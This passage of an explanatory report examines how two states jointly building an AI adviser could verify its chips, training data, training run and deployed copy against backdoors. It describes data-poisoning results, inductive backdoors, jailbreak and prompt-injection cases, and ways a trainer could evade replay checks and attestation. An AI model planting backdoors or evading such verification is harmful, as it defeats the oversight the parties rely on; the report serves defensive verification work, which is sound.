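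If the adviser clears Belmark on one state's computer and convicts it on the other's, the states shouldn't dismiss the difference as rounding. They could agree to send near-ties to human judges instead of counting them as rulings. They could also convert the adviser entirely to whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition doesn't matter and every properly working chip must give the same answer.

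Another option is to choose equipment at random, as arms-control inspectors do. Suppose the training site needs 500 chips. The states buy 1,000 and, after delivery, use a fresh joint seed to pick 500 for training and 60 for destruction. Technicians strip the 60 chips layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the circuits with the design. If somebody has tampered with 5% of the delivery, the chance that the 60 include at least one bad chip is at least

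1 − 0.95⁶⁰

or about 95%. If only one chip is bad, the chance of picking it for scanning is 6%, and the chance that it ends up in the training site is 50%. One chip could be enough to do damage, since the chips pool their results at each step. Random selection is therefore best against widespread tampering, while comparing results across both sides' equipment may catch a single bad chip.

Inspectors also need a trustworthy design to compare the scan with. Warnecke and colleagues point out that no such design exists if the designer or a supplier of the design added the hidden circuit. The inspectors would then have to work out what each part of the chip does, across billions of transistors.

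## Can inspectors clear the training data?

Inspectors have no agreed formula or design to compare training data with, and there is far too much of it for people to read.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 190,000 years to finish the larger set. Developers often take such text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month.

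### How little poison is enough

If an attacker needed to control a certain share of the training data, bigger datasets would be safer. One earlier experiment poisoned 0.1% of the training data, which for DeepSeek would mean about 33 billion tokens. Few attackers could hope to plant that much.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, and some of the smaller ones on half or twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each version three times with different seeds. The documents taught a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

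The backdoor didn't take hold reliably in any model with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which didn't protect them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. They also fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor.

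Gibberish is a crude behaviour, and the team chose it partly because it is easy to measure. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for harder behaviours, such as writing flawed code. The team also did not put its poisoned pre-trained models through realistic safety training, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. A backdoor that makes the river adviser excuse Belmark's shortfalls might take many more than 250 documents to create, or might not survive fine-tuning. But the adviser has 7 billion weights, well within the range of sizes tested.

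Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the dataset, not writing enough of it. This is less reassuring for joint builders, because Belmark will supply its own dam records and river histories and can put chosen text in them.

### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

Inspectors who read documents at random face the same odds as testers who try random inputs. Their chance of finding at least one poisoned document is about 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number they read and p is now the poisoned share of the dataset. With 250 poisoned documents among a billion, they must read about 12 million for a 95% chance. At two minutes each, this takes 400,000 hours, or about 200 person-years. The river adviser's dataset has only 200 million documents, so the same search would take 2.4 million readings, or 40 person-years, which two governments could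 afford.

If the poisoned documents all share an unusual phrase, finding one may be enough, because software can then search for the rest. If they have nothing obvious in common, inspectors have to find them one at a time. To reduce 250 poisoned documents to 100, which was too few to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, inspectors would have to read about 60% of the dataset. For a billion documents, that would take 10,000 person-years.

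Software can read every document. Suppose a filter flags 90% of poisoned documents and 0.1% of clean ones. From the same billion documents, it would flag 225 poisoned ones and about a million clean ones, so about one flagged document in 4,400 would be poisoned. Checking them all by hand would take about 17 person-years. The states could instead delete everything the filter flags. They would lose about a thousandth of their data, and the 25 poisoned documents left may well be too few to matter.

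False alarms are therefore manageable. The 90% figure is more worrying, because nobody can measure it for a kind of poison they have never seen. The states can test the filter on poisoned documents they write themselves, but Belmark's secret ones may look quite different.

### Why recognition is the harder problem

A person would have recognised the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment, since each contained a long run of random text, but other poison looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of several filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most versions of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best found fewer than half. The attack was designed to extract private data rather than plant a backdoor, but its examples resembled normal training material, as the examples used to plant a well-disguised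 backdoor would.

Some filters do much better but still leave too much poisoned data. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes one for a program that recognises spoken commands. In most cases it removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings, and it never removed more than 8% of the clean ones. In one test it removed 99% of the poisoned recordings but left 54, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack succeed much more often.

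Another approach is to compare new data with a small set that people have already checked. This depends heavily on how well they checked it. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites a study of five such defences, all of which failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A single bad image among 100 made one of them worse than guessing. If Astria and Belmark use a trusted set, both should check all of it.

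All these filters check individual examples for problems. In 2025, researchers at Truthful AI and the MATS research programme showed that a model can learn harmful behaviour from examples that are individually harmless. Banerjee describes their experiments in an essay that preceded the report with Aarne. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. No single detail identified Hitler, but the model put them together and took on a broadly malicious Hitler persona.

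Another experiment used the *Terminator* films, in which the same machine is a killer in the first film and a protector in the second. The researchers trained a model only on the protector's behaviour. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the killer's goals. Neither the trigger nor the killer's behaviour appeared in the data. The researchers called this an inductive backdoor because the model inferred both from its earlier training.

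A search for suspicious phrases can't find an inductive backdoor, and an inspector who reads every document may correctly judge each one harmless. Someone who saw the 90 details side by side might guess who they described, so inspectors should read related documents together. That is practical for a fine-tuning set with a few thousand examples. In a large web collection, the related documents could be millions of pages apart, and the inspector would first have to guess what connects them.

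These experiments show that inspectors can't clear a training set by checking its documents one by one. However, the experiments fine-tuned models on small sets chosen for the purpose, so they don't show that someone could create an inductive backdoor by slipping harmless facts into pre-training data, where they would be mixed in with billions of others.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

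The effect of a poisoned document can depend on the clean ones around it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Homeopathic Learning* using names from an 1838 American bird book, some of which are no longer used. They fine-tuned two small language models on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an outdated name. The models then answered general questions from Michael in a 19th-century style at most 10% of the time.

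Next, the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names from the same book that are still in use. The 19th-century style then appeared in 72% of one model's answers to Michael and 77% of the other's, but remained rare in answers to other users. The clean data had turned a faint tendency into a backdoor with the name Michael as its trigger.

Clarke and colleagues found similar effects elsewhere. In an image classifier, adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits raised a backdoor's success rate on unpoisoned types of digit from 10% to 61%. In another test, they fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on tasks, paired with a prompt that asked for cheating. Under that prompt, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about 7% of the time. The rate rose to about 16% when clean examples made up most of the data, but there was no increase under a normal prompt.

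Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Every one involves both a bird question and the name Michael, so either could account for the old-fashioned answers. Training tends to tie the style to the bird question, the more prominent feature, and the model then shows little of the style in other conversations. The clean examples have bird questions without old-fashioned answers, so only the name Michael can account for the style.

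They express this in a simple formula for the fraction of the hidden trait that the model shows when it meets the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. In an experiment with the same amounts of data, where each example was a list of numbers written by a model, adding the clean examples raised the measured rate from 0% to 72%.

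This work covers fine-tuning of models with up to 8 billion weights, and nobody has tested it in pre-training. In the experiments, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again once the poisoned examples became very rare. In the gibberish study, clean data made little difference either way. But a developer could not have relied on clean data to cancel the effect of the poisoned examples in either study.

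Astria and Belmark might test a suspicious batch of documents by training a small model on it, but they should also test the full mixture, because a batch that passes alone could still create a backdoor when combined with the other data. Closely matching data strengthens this effect most, which matters because the two states had agreed that when one strikes out a source, another of the same kind will replace it. Even an innocent replacement could supply the missing contrast.

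Clarke and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, removing features that reveal where an example came from, such as a template that only one source uses. This would eliminate one kind of trigger.

### Knowing where the data came from

If inspectors can't tell from a document's content whether it is safe, its provenance, the record of where it came from and who changed it, may help. The basic tool is the fingerprint, which small developers already use on whole datasets. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes 806 fingerprinted files that together hold about 805 billion tokens. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run designed so that outsiders can audit it. The run uses about 450 billion tokens from named public datasets, and the seed fully determines the order in which the model reads them. Either dataset would be more than large enough for the river adviser.

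A fingerprint can't show that a file was safe when somebody fingerprinted it. The OPEN-1B developers mostly relied on filtering by the original datasets' makers. This was a reasonable way to save work, but an auditor who wants to trust the result has to trust those makers too.

Web pages can also change after inspection. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who downloads one gets whatever the pages contain that day. Inspectors could approve a page in March, and the training program could read a different version in June. The states can prevent this by storing their own copy of every page, computing fingerprints from the copy, and cutting the training computers off from the web.

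This doesn't help if someone altered the page before the states copied it, which can happen even on a trusted website. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that a dataset takes from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set. That last share is about 1,700 times what was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in the 13-billion-weight model. The states could compare copies from different dates and look closely at any passage that appears in only one.

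Records also protect against insiders. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that AI companies keep tamper-proof records of all training data, so that an employee can't slip in an unrecorded file. The company could filter the data before training and keep it for auditors to use afterwards. Forethought expects this to give defenders a strong advantage, though it calls the note rough and wants teams of attackers and defenders to test the idea. It also warns that an attacker who can test documents on the company's filter may keep adjusting them until they pass.

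### Was DeepSeek R1 poisoned?

The alleged poisoning of DeepSeek R1 would be an important precedent if it happened, because one outsider would have backdoored a major commercial model through public data. Banerjee and Aarne state it as fact, but their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), a blog post co-written by the supposed attacker.

Pliny the Liberator had published a repository of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules, for more than 25 models. According to the post, someone asked R1 to look into Pliny's work and then "liberate" itself in the same way. R1 complied without searching the web. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had learned to do this from the repository.

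That is plausible, but the post shows none of R1's training data. It also reports no comparison, such as the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. Without one, the result is weak evidence, because R1 was easy to jailbreak anyway. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) covers a test in which every attempt to jailbreak DeepSeek worked. R1 might also have known about Pliny from ordinary articles and played along.

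In a similar case around the same time, Pliny jailbroke Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a short prompt that made it search the web and find instructions Pliny had left there. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher, told The Stack that this was indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it reads while working. Simonovich added that it would become data poisoning if a model had learned from the same repositories in training.

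It is also uncertain whether Pliny meant to affect R1. Banerjee's essay says Pliny's public jailbreaks also affected xAI's Grok 4, and calls that case inadvertent. Banerjee knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned public repositories. If Pliny only published jailbreaks for others to use, any effect on R1 was an accident, and R1 did not have a backdoor in the strict sense.

The R1 case is best treated as a credible but unproven report that public text changed how a commercial model behaved. To settle it, someone would have to find the text in DeepSeek's training data, which isn't public, then train a version of the model without it and try the prompt again. Joint builders would have complete records, so they could run this test if their own model did something similar.

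### What the defences cost

The easiest defence is to remove duplicates, which many developers already do because repeated text wastes computing time. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a collection of web documents that shrank from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion, mostly in this way. Removing duplicates would leave only one copy of a poisoned page that appears on a thousand sites, but it would not remove any of 250 poisoned documents with different wording.

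*SAGE* notes that some filters discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison. Joint builders can at least make their filters hard to evade by freezing the dataset before each state runs a filter that the other has never seen. Belmark would then have to choose its poisoned documents without knowing what Astria's filter detects.

Either state could abuse a private filter just as it could abuse the right to strike out documents. The states could agree to have people from both sides read any flagged documents about the river or the treaty, and to delete the other flagged documents without argument. Few of the 200 million documents will be about the river, so the reading shouldn't take long.

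Inspectors can also start from the finished model. If the adviser gives a strange ruling, they can try to trace it to the training examples that contributed most. One method compares the gradient of each example with the gradient of the suspicious answer to estimate how much that example pushed the model towards it. This takes a lot of computation because every example needs its own gradient. *TraceGuard* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, limited one such analysis to 512 clean and 512 poisoned examples for each attack. The adviser's training data has about 200,000 times as many documents. Tracing is therefore more practical once inspectors have a shortlist, and they need to have seen the bad behaviour first.

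Banerjee suggests looking for the behaviour itself by running the whole training set through the finished model and watching what it does. If the data contains the trigger, the model will process it, which could expose the gibberish backdoor, for example. Processing the text once takes roughly a third of the computing that training did, and having the model write a reply to each document would add to that. The method also needs complete records, because a trigger in an unrecorded file would never be run through the model. And it would miss an inductive backdoor, since its trigger, such as the year 1984, need not appear anywhere in the data.

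The states could also use fewer sources. *Common Corpus* (2025) offers about 2 trillion tokens of public-domain or openly licensed text, and two small models trained on it performed about as well as comparable multilingual models. Openly licensed text is easier to share with inspectors, but it isn't necessarily safe, since anyone can edit some openly licensed websites. Using only this corpus would be a severe limit for a frontier developer, because 2 trillion tokens is about 6% of what DeepSeek used.

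The river adviser needs far less data. At 20 tokens per weight, it would train on about 140 billion tokens, or 7% of Common Corpus. The states could fix the full collection first, then use their joint seed to select the 7%. If the collection contained 250 poisoned documents, about 18 would reach the adviser on average. An attacker who wanted 250 to get through would have to plant around 3,600, which gives inspectors more chances to notice. The defence works because poisoning depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data, and the states give up only data they didn't need.

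They could go further and prefer old text, because Belmark can't have written a newspaper article in 1990 to mislead an adviser that nobody had thought of yet. The states would need to confirm the article's date, perhaps by comparing scans from libraries in different countries. An adviser trained mainly on old text would know less about recent engineering and might write in a dated style, but neither matters much for judging dam reports.

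It would still need some recent material on the treaty and the dams. If that came to 100,000 documents, people could read all of it in under two person-years. Belmark also has the most influence over this part of the data, since many of the documents would come from its own agencies. Readers from Astria should see the whole collection, including the reports that Belmark decided not to submit, because nobody can spot an omission by reading only the documents that were submitted.

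## How could anyone confirm that these inputs produced these weights?

Astria and Belmark could inspect the code, the data and the machines, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoored adviser. Someone might have trained a poisoned model elsewhere and copied it in, or run a few extra training steps on unlisted documents. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that even a developer who publishes a model's code, data and weights has not shown that the weights came from that code and data.

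Testing the trainer doesn't help much. Suppose an auditor sends various datasets to a company that trains models for customers, then examines the models it returns. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) prove that the company can cheat by building a signature check into its training service, like the one Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a model. The service runs a different training program when a dataset contains a validly signed message, and no practical test by the auditor will reveal this. Bell and colleagues were worried about services that leak private data, but the secret program could also plant a backdoor.

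The states therefore need evidence about the training run itself.

### Running the training again

The most direct check is to repeat the run from the recorded inputs and compare the weights. But the weights usually differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with the run. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. On a machine that keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If the machine adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. A training chip splits each long sum into thousands of parts that it adds at the same time, and different chips split it differently. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences carry through the run. If Astria repeats the training and gets different weights, it can't tell whether the difference comes from rounding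 or from something Belmark did.

Most machine-learning software has a setting that makes a run repeat exactly on the same machine, but not on a different one. Gensyn, the company behind *OPEN-1B*, wrote software that gives identical results on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. It adds numbers in the same order everywhere. It always multiplies and adds in two separate operations, because chips that combine them round once instead of twice. Apple's chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes the others do the same. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so the number of chips sharing the work doesn't change it.

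Training a model with 1.6 billion weights this way took about 28 days on 48 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about five times as long as standard software would have taken on the same cluster. Computing a fingerprint added about 6 seconds to each step, which otherwise took 22. To save time, Gensyn used 8-bit arithmetic, which made the model's predictions somewhat worse than those of the same model trained conventionally.

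Getting exactly the same results from two runs slows training much less if both use the same type of chip and the same software. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports a slowdown of 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. The slowdown would currently be far greater for models so large that single layers have to be spread over several chips. Identical chips would also reproduce any tampering that they share, so states that don't trust their chips have a reason to use Gensyn's slower method.

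The river adviser is small enough for either method. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so the adviser's run would need about a third more than OPEN-1B's, or about 1,800 chip-days. Even with the slower method, the states' 500 chips could repeat the run in about four days. A frontier developer would find a full replay much harder. Peigné and colleagues assume a budget of $100 million for a run on the scale of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, so replaying it would cost roughly another $100 million even with no slowdown.

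*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes another way to match results across different chips. The trainer records which way certain intermediate results rounded, and the auditor's software rounds them the same way. The records take up a lot of space, and the experiments covered only small models, with 23 million and 117 million weights. The paper also adapts a method for settling disputes. If two runs end with different fingerprints, the parties compare fingerprints from the halfway point, then keep halving the stretch that contains the first divergence. The adviser's run would have about 30,000 steps if its batches were as large as OPEN-1B's, so 15 comparisons would find the first step on which the states disagree, and a judge would have to repeat only that step.

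### Replaying part of the run

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and six colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a check that needs less computation. The trainer saves a series of checkpoints and records the batches used between them. A verifier chooses some of the segments between checkpoints, replays them, and accepts each one if the resulting weights are close enough to the next checkpoint. All seven later co-wrote "Proof-of-Learning is currently more broken than you think". One difficulty is deciding what counts as close enough, since a backdoor may change the weights very little.

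A model briefly does unusually well on text it has just seen. A verifier using proof-of-training-data (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) can therefore test whether each checkpoint remembers the documents that the trainer says came just before it. Someone looking for a backdoor most needs to find data that was secretly added. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) explains that the test does little to reveal such data, because a model can remember the listed documents and learn from secret ones as well.

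Any method that replays only part of a run can also miss tampering in the rest. The odds follow the same formula as for random tests of a finished model. If 100 of a run's 10,000 segments were altered, replaying a random 5% of the run catches at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If only one segment was altered, replaying 5% catches it only 5% of the time. The verifier must also choose the segments after the trainer has committed to every checkpoint, because a trainer who knew the choice in advance would tamper somewhere else.

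An attacker therefore has good reason to confine the tampering to one segment. The crudest way is to overwrite the weights partway through that segment with a set prepared elsewhere. If the attacker trains honestly from then on, every later segment will replay perfectly.

A single training step can also have a large effect. In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models, none with more than 1.5 billion weights, for one step on a batch in which a quarter of the examples taught them to refuse requests containing a trigger. Afterwards, the models refused 69–88% of requests with the trigger, but also about 15–46% of ordinary requests, which any tester would notice. A subtle backdoor planted early in pre-training might need many more steps to survive. If an attacker had to put 250 poisoned documents into 250 different segments, replaying 1% of the run would catch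 at least one of them about 92% of the time.

Seddik and colleagues propose checking every step but doing less work on each. In their method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, the auditor starts from the weights before the step, freezes the early layers, and recomputes the update for only the last few. If the trainer secretly used a different batch, the trainer's last layers should differ from the auditor's by more than chance would explain. The check can take as little as a third of the time the training step takes. Recomputing only the final layer revealed the switch in most of the models when about 10% of the batch was poisoned. For one model, 50% had to be poisoned unless the auditor recomputed a few more layers.

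The method requires identical hardware and becomes less accurate if several steps pass between checks. Seddik and colleagues tested it only in fine-tuning, with at least 10% of the batch poisoned. A pre-training batch for the adviser would hold about 6,700 documents, so one poisoned document would be 0.015% of it.

### Hiding inside the tolerance

Unless the builders force exact results, replaying an honest training run on different chips won't reproduce the weights exactly, so the verifier has to allow for some error. A cheat can exploit this by making changes small enough to stay within the tolerance. Longer segments of training need a wider tolerance because rounding differences build up between checkpoints.

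*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a dishonest trainer could change a model's answers while staying within a verifier's tolerance. The simulated trainer added a push towards a chosen wrong answer to each update, as strong as the tolerance allowed. The targets were 100 examples that the model only just got right. With no verifier, the trainer changed the answers on 86 of the 100 for the language model Qwen3-4B. Under a version of proof-of-learning, the trainer changed none of them when the verifier checked single steps, but all of them when it checked segments of 2,000 steps. For an image classifier, 60% of the attacks worked even with single-step segments.

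Ordinary performance tests would probably have missed this. In another run, the trainer changed the image classifier's answers on all ten chosen targets, while its overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

Su and colleagues' own system, OVIG, uses a more careful tolerance:

1. Before the job starts, someone trains honestly for a short time, replays the work on several types of chip, and measures how far the gradients differ.
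2. The trainer does the job and commits to the checkpoint at the end of each segment.
3. A random draw selects some of the segments.
4. A committee replays each one. It then computes the gradient at its own final weights and at the trainer's, using the same batch, and compares the two.

The committee looks at the full distribution of differences across the weights, because a single total could hide a large change to a few of them.

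Under OVIG, the same attack changed no answers at any segment length up to 2,000 steps. With single-step segments, 100 manipulated steps typically moved the language model about 1/70,000 of the way to the wrong answer. If these effects added up linearly, a million manipulated steps would move it about a seventh of the way. Su and colleagues didn't test a run that long, or an attack that teaches the model a general trigger. OVIG also caught every replayed segment in which the trainer had skipped a tenth of the batch or altered the input data.

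Replaying 5% of a run with a committee of five added 14.3% to the computation. That figure is for fine-tuning about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, so it is weak evidence of how much computation replay would add to a full pre-training run. OVIG also leaves out attacks on the optimizer state, the running averages that many training programs carry from one step to the next.

A 5% sample will usually miss a single altered segment, so OVIG relies on a deposit that the trainer loses if caught. With a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting honest work, Su and colleagues' formula requires a deposit of roughly 21 times what the backdoor is worth to the trainer. This could work for a cloud company tempted to cut corners, but Belmark might value control of the river more than any sum it could deposit. The committee also decides by majority vote, which doesn't help when two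 states disagree.

### Recording every step

Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma's system, records every training step and replays a random 1% of them. For each step, it stores fingerprints of the batch, the optimizer state, and a compact summary of the weights before and after. It signs each entry together with the previous one, so nobody can later remove or insert a step without breaking the chain.

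The system computes the summary by combining the weights in a fixed set of ways and keeping only the results. A change that leaves all these results the same must alter many weights. Liu and Sharma tried to alter the behaviour of a model with 100 million weights without changing its summary, but the system detected every meaningful change.

The system was tested on models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. For the largest, split across two chips, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. It almost always detected added, removed and substituted data when there was enough to poison a model by the standards of earlier research. However, these tests spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch by sampling. If someone poisons a single step and keeps the rest of the record consistent, replaying 1% of the steps will miss it 99% of the time.

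The system also works only if the trainer can't interfere with the program that signs the record. That program runs on the trainer's own computer and is protected mainly by code deliberately made hard to reverse-engineer. This seems adequate for the public leaderboard of research models that Liu and Sharma built the system for, but an intelligence service could put far more effort into breaking it. Astria and Belmark could run the program on a separate machine that both states guard. They could also replay every step instead of 1%, and use the record to find where a mismatch begins.

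### Proving the computation

Replay requires the other side to see the code and the data. A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a computation followed agreed rules without revealing the private inputs. Checking the proof takes seconds at most, but producing it takes far longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to an existing model, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, one day of training would take nearly three years to prove on the same chips.

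AI chips are fast because they use low-precision arithmetic, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic, often on much larger numbers. A proof also has to account for every intermediate result. Proving a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory. Even for a basic classifier of handwritten digits, Bell and colleagues needed three hours on a laptop to prove a privacy property, down from about 100 hours with the previous method.

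Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the full training of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. They instead prove a property of the finished model, such as how well it predicts texts that an auditor chooses. The main operations in this proof take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training was. But a backdoored model could score just as well, so this is another test of the finished model.

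*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reported an estimate that proofs of training would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, but Peigné and colleagues think they can reduce the extra cost for the trainer to about 2–10% by proving only samples of the computation. The trainer commits to the inputs beforehand and publishes fingerprints of intermediate results during the run. A device on the network cables records what the machines send one another, which makes it harder to fake a run. The auditor then picks a step and some of the numbers computed in it, and the trainer has to prove that those numbers are correct.

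If the auditor checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries in a table of results, they will almost certainly catch an error that affects 1% of the table, but they would miss one that affects one entry in 10,000 about 63% of the time. The auditor also checks only a sample of the steps, so tampering with a single step could go unnoticed.

So far this is only a design. Peigné and colleagues expect a working proof of concept to take about three years and list thirteen open problems. Nobody has used this approach to prove the gradient computation for a model with even a million weights. The design also does not cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, both common at the frontier. Astria and Belmark would gain little from it because they can already see all the inputs.

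### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Through a process called attestation, the hardware can also sign a report of which software it loaded, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys. Aguirre and Millet describe a prototype, AICert, that uses a security chip found in most servers to tie the fingerprints of the code and data to the fingerprint of the weights. In 2024, it worked only for fine-tuning, had not had an outside audit, and was not designed to detect poisoned data.

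Attestation adds little overhead compared with proofs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protected training on eight chips ran 10–13% slower, and that running a finished model was 1–3% slower if engineers set the system up well. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a stake in the technology, and they did not test its security.

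Researchers have broken this security several times. In 2025 they disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from protected machines using a device fitted between the memory and its slot. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail obtained a key that Intel's system uses to certify attestation. Someone with such a key could sign a report that software ran when it had not. The same paper presents a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that recovers the secret behind their attestation keys.

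Protection on Nvidia's AI chips doesn't avoid this problem. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that this protection depends on the same assumptions made about the Intel or AMD processor that controls the chip. Some designs, including *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting facts about large generative models, don't try to defend against physical attacks.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the two 2025 attacks to the way the processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can fix. It also notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack, because an attacker has to get inside to fit the device. This reassures a customer who trusts the data centre, but is much less reassuring to a state whose rival owns it. At the states' shared site, neither side could open a server without the other's guards seeing. Attestation would take little to add there, but the states should still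 replay the run.

### The copy in use

All of these methods deal with the weights at the end of training. Aguirre and Millet warn that a provider could pass an audit and then deploy a different model. The river commission's computer can check the file's fingerprint whenever it loads the adviser, but this works only if the file never changes.

Developers often change the weights file on purpose, storing each weight with fewer bits to make the model smaller and faster. Going from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the adviser from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, and the new file would have a different fingerprint. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider might serve a smaller or more heavily compressed model than it advertises. Comparing a few answers with the original model's wouldn't show whether the provider had done this, because legitimate compression changes some answers too.

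The states should treat compression as the last step of training. They would agree on the program, run it on the signed weights, and sign the fingerprint of the result. Simple rounding is quick, so each state can repeat it in full. As with the compiled adviser, they should also run the agreed tests on the compressed version.

If a state can't inspect the commission's computer, it could ask for a proof that each ruling came from the signed weights. Such proofs are far easier to produce than proofs of training, and they are getting faster. One earlier system needed over 13 minutes to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. Xia and colleagues list a newer commercial system with a reported speed of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight model on one H100. At that speed, a 500-token ruling would take about ten seconds.

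Such a proof still wouldn't show that the surrounding software gave the adviser the right input. The states can fingerprint that software and the standing instructions it supplies. If the adviser uses a search tool, the search results will change from day to day, so the states need to log them.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, describes a design in which devices on the network cables record what goes in and out. Isolated machines re-run a random sample of the records to check that only approved models and approved surrounding software produced the answers. A data centre that handles millions of requests has to rely on sampling, but the river commission might issue only a few rulings a week, so the states can compare their two copies of the adviser on every ruling.

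## What if earlier AI models produced the data, the rewards and the code?

Replaying a training run can confirm which documents a model was trained on. But other AI models may have written many of those documents, and a backdoor in one of those models might have affected what it wrote.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models whose developers published their data and code. Four of the models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of which are synthetic. Two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, generated much of the synthetic text. GPT-OSS generated 259 million programming tasks. The developers checked little of this text. They didn't run the generated programs or compare most of the mathematical solutions with known answers, because they expected a wrong step to be one bad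 example among thousands of good ones. That reasoning holds for accidental errors, but a planted pattern would repeat across documents instead of averaging out.

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar share, with over 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated for a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. Synthetic text can be new or a model's rewording of an existing web page. *BeyondWeb* (2025) notes that OpenAI presented synthetic data as a key innovation in developing GPT-5.

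Models also filter web text, choose between answers and grade other models' work. Banerjee and Aarne cite reports that AI was writing 25–30% of new code at major technology companies, and that it wrote all the code that the creator of Anthropic's coding tool contributed in December 2025. AI can run part of the training too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 acted as a researcher and trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored close to the released one on the ten kinds of misbehaviour tested.

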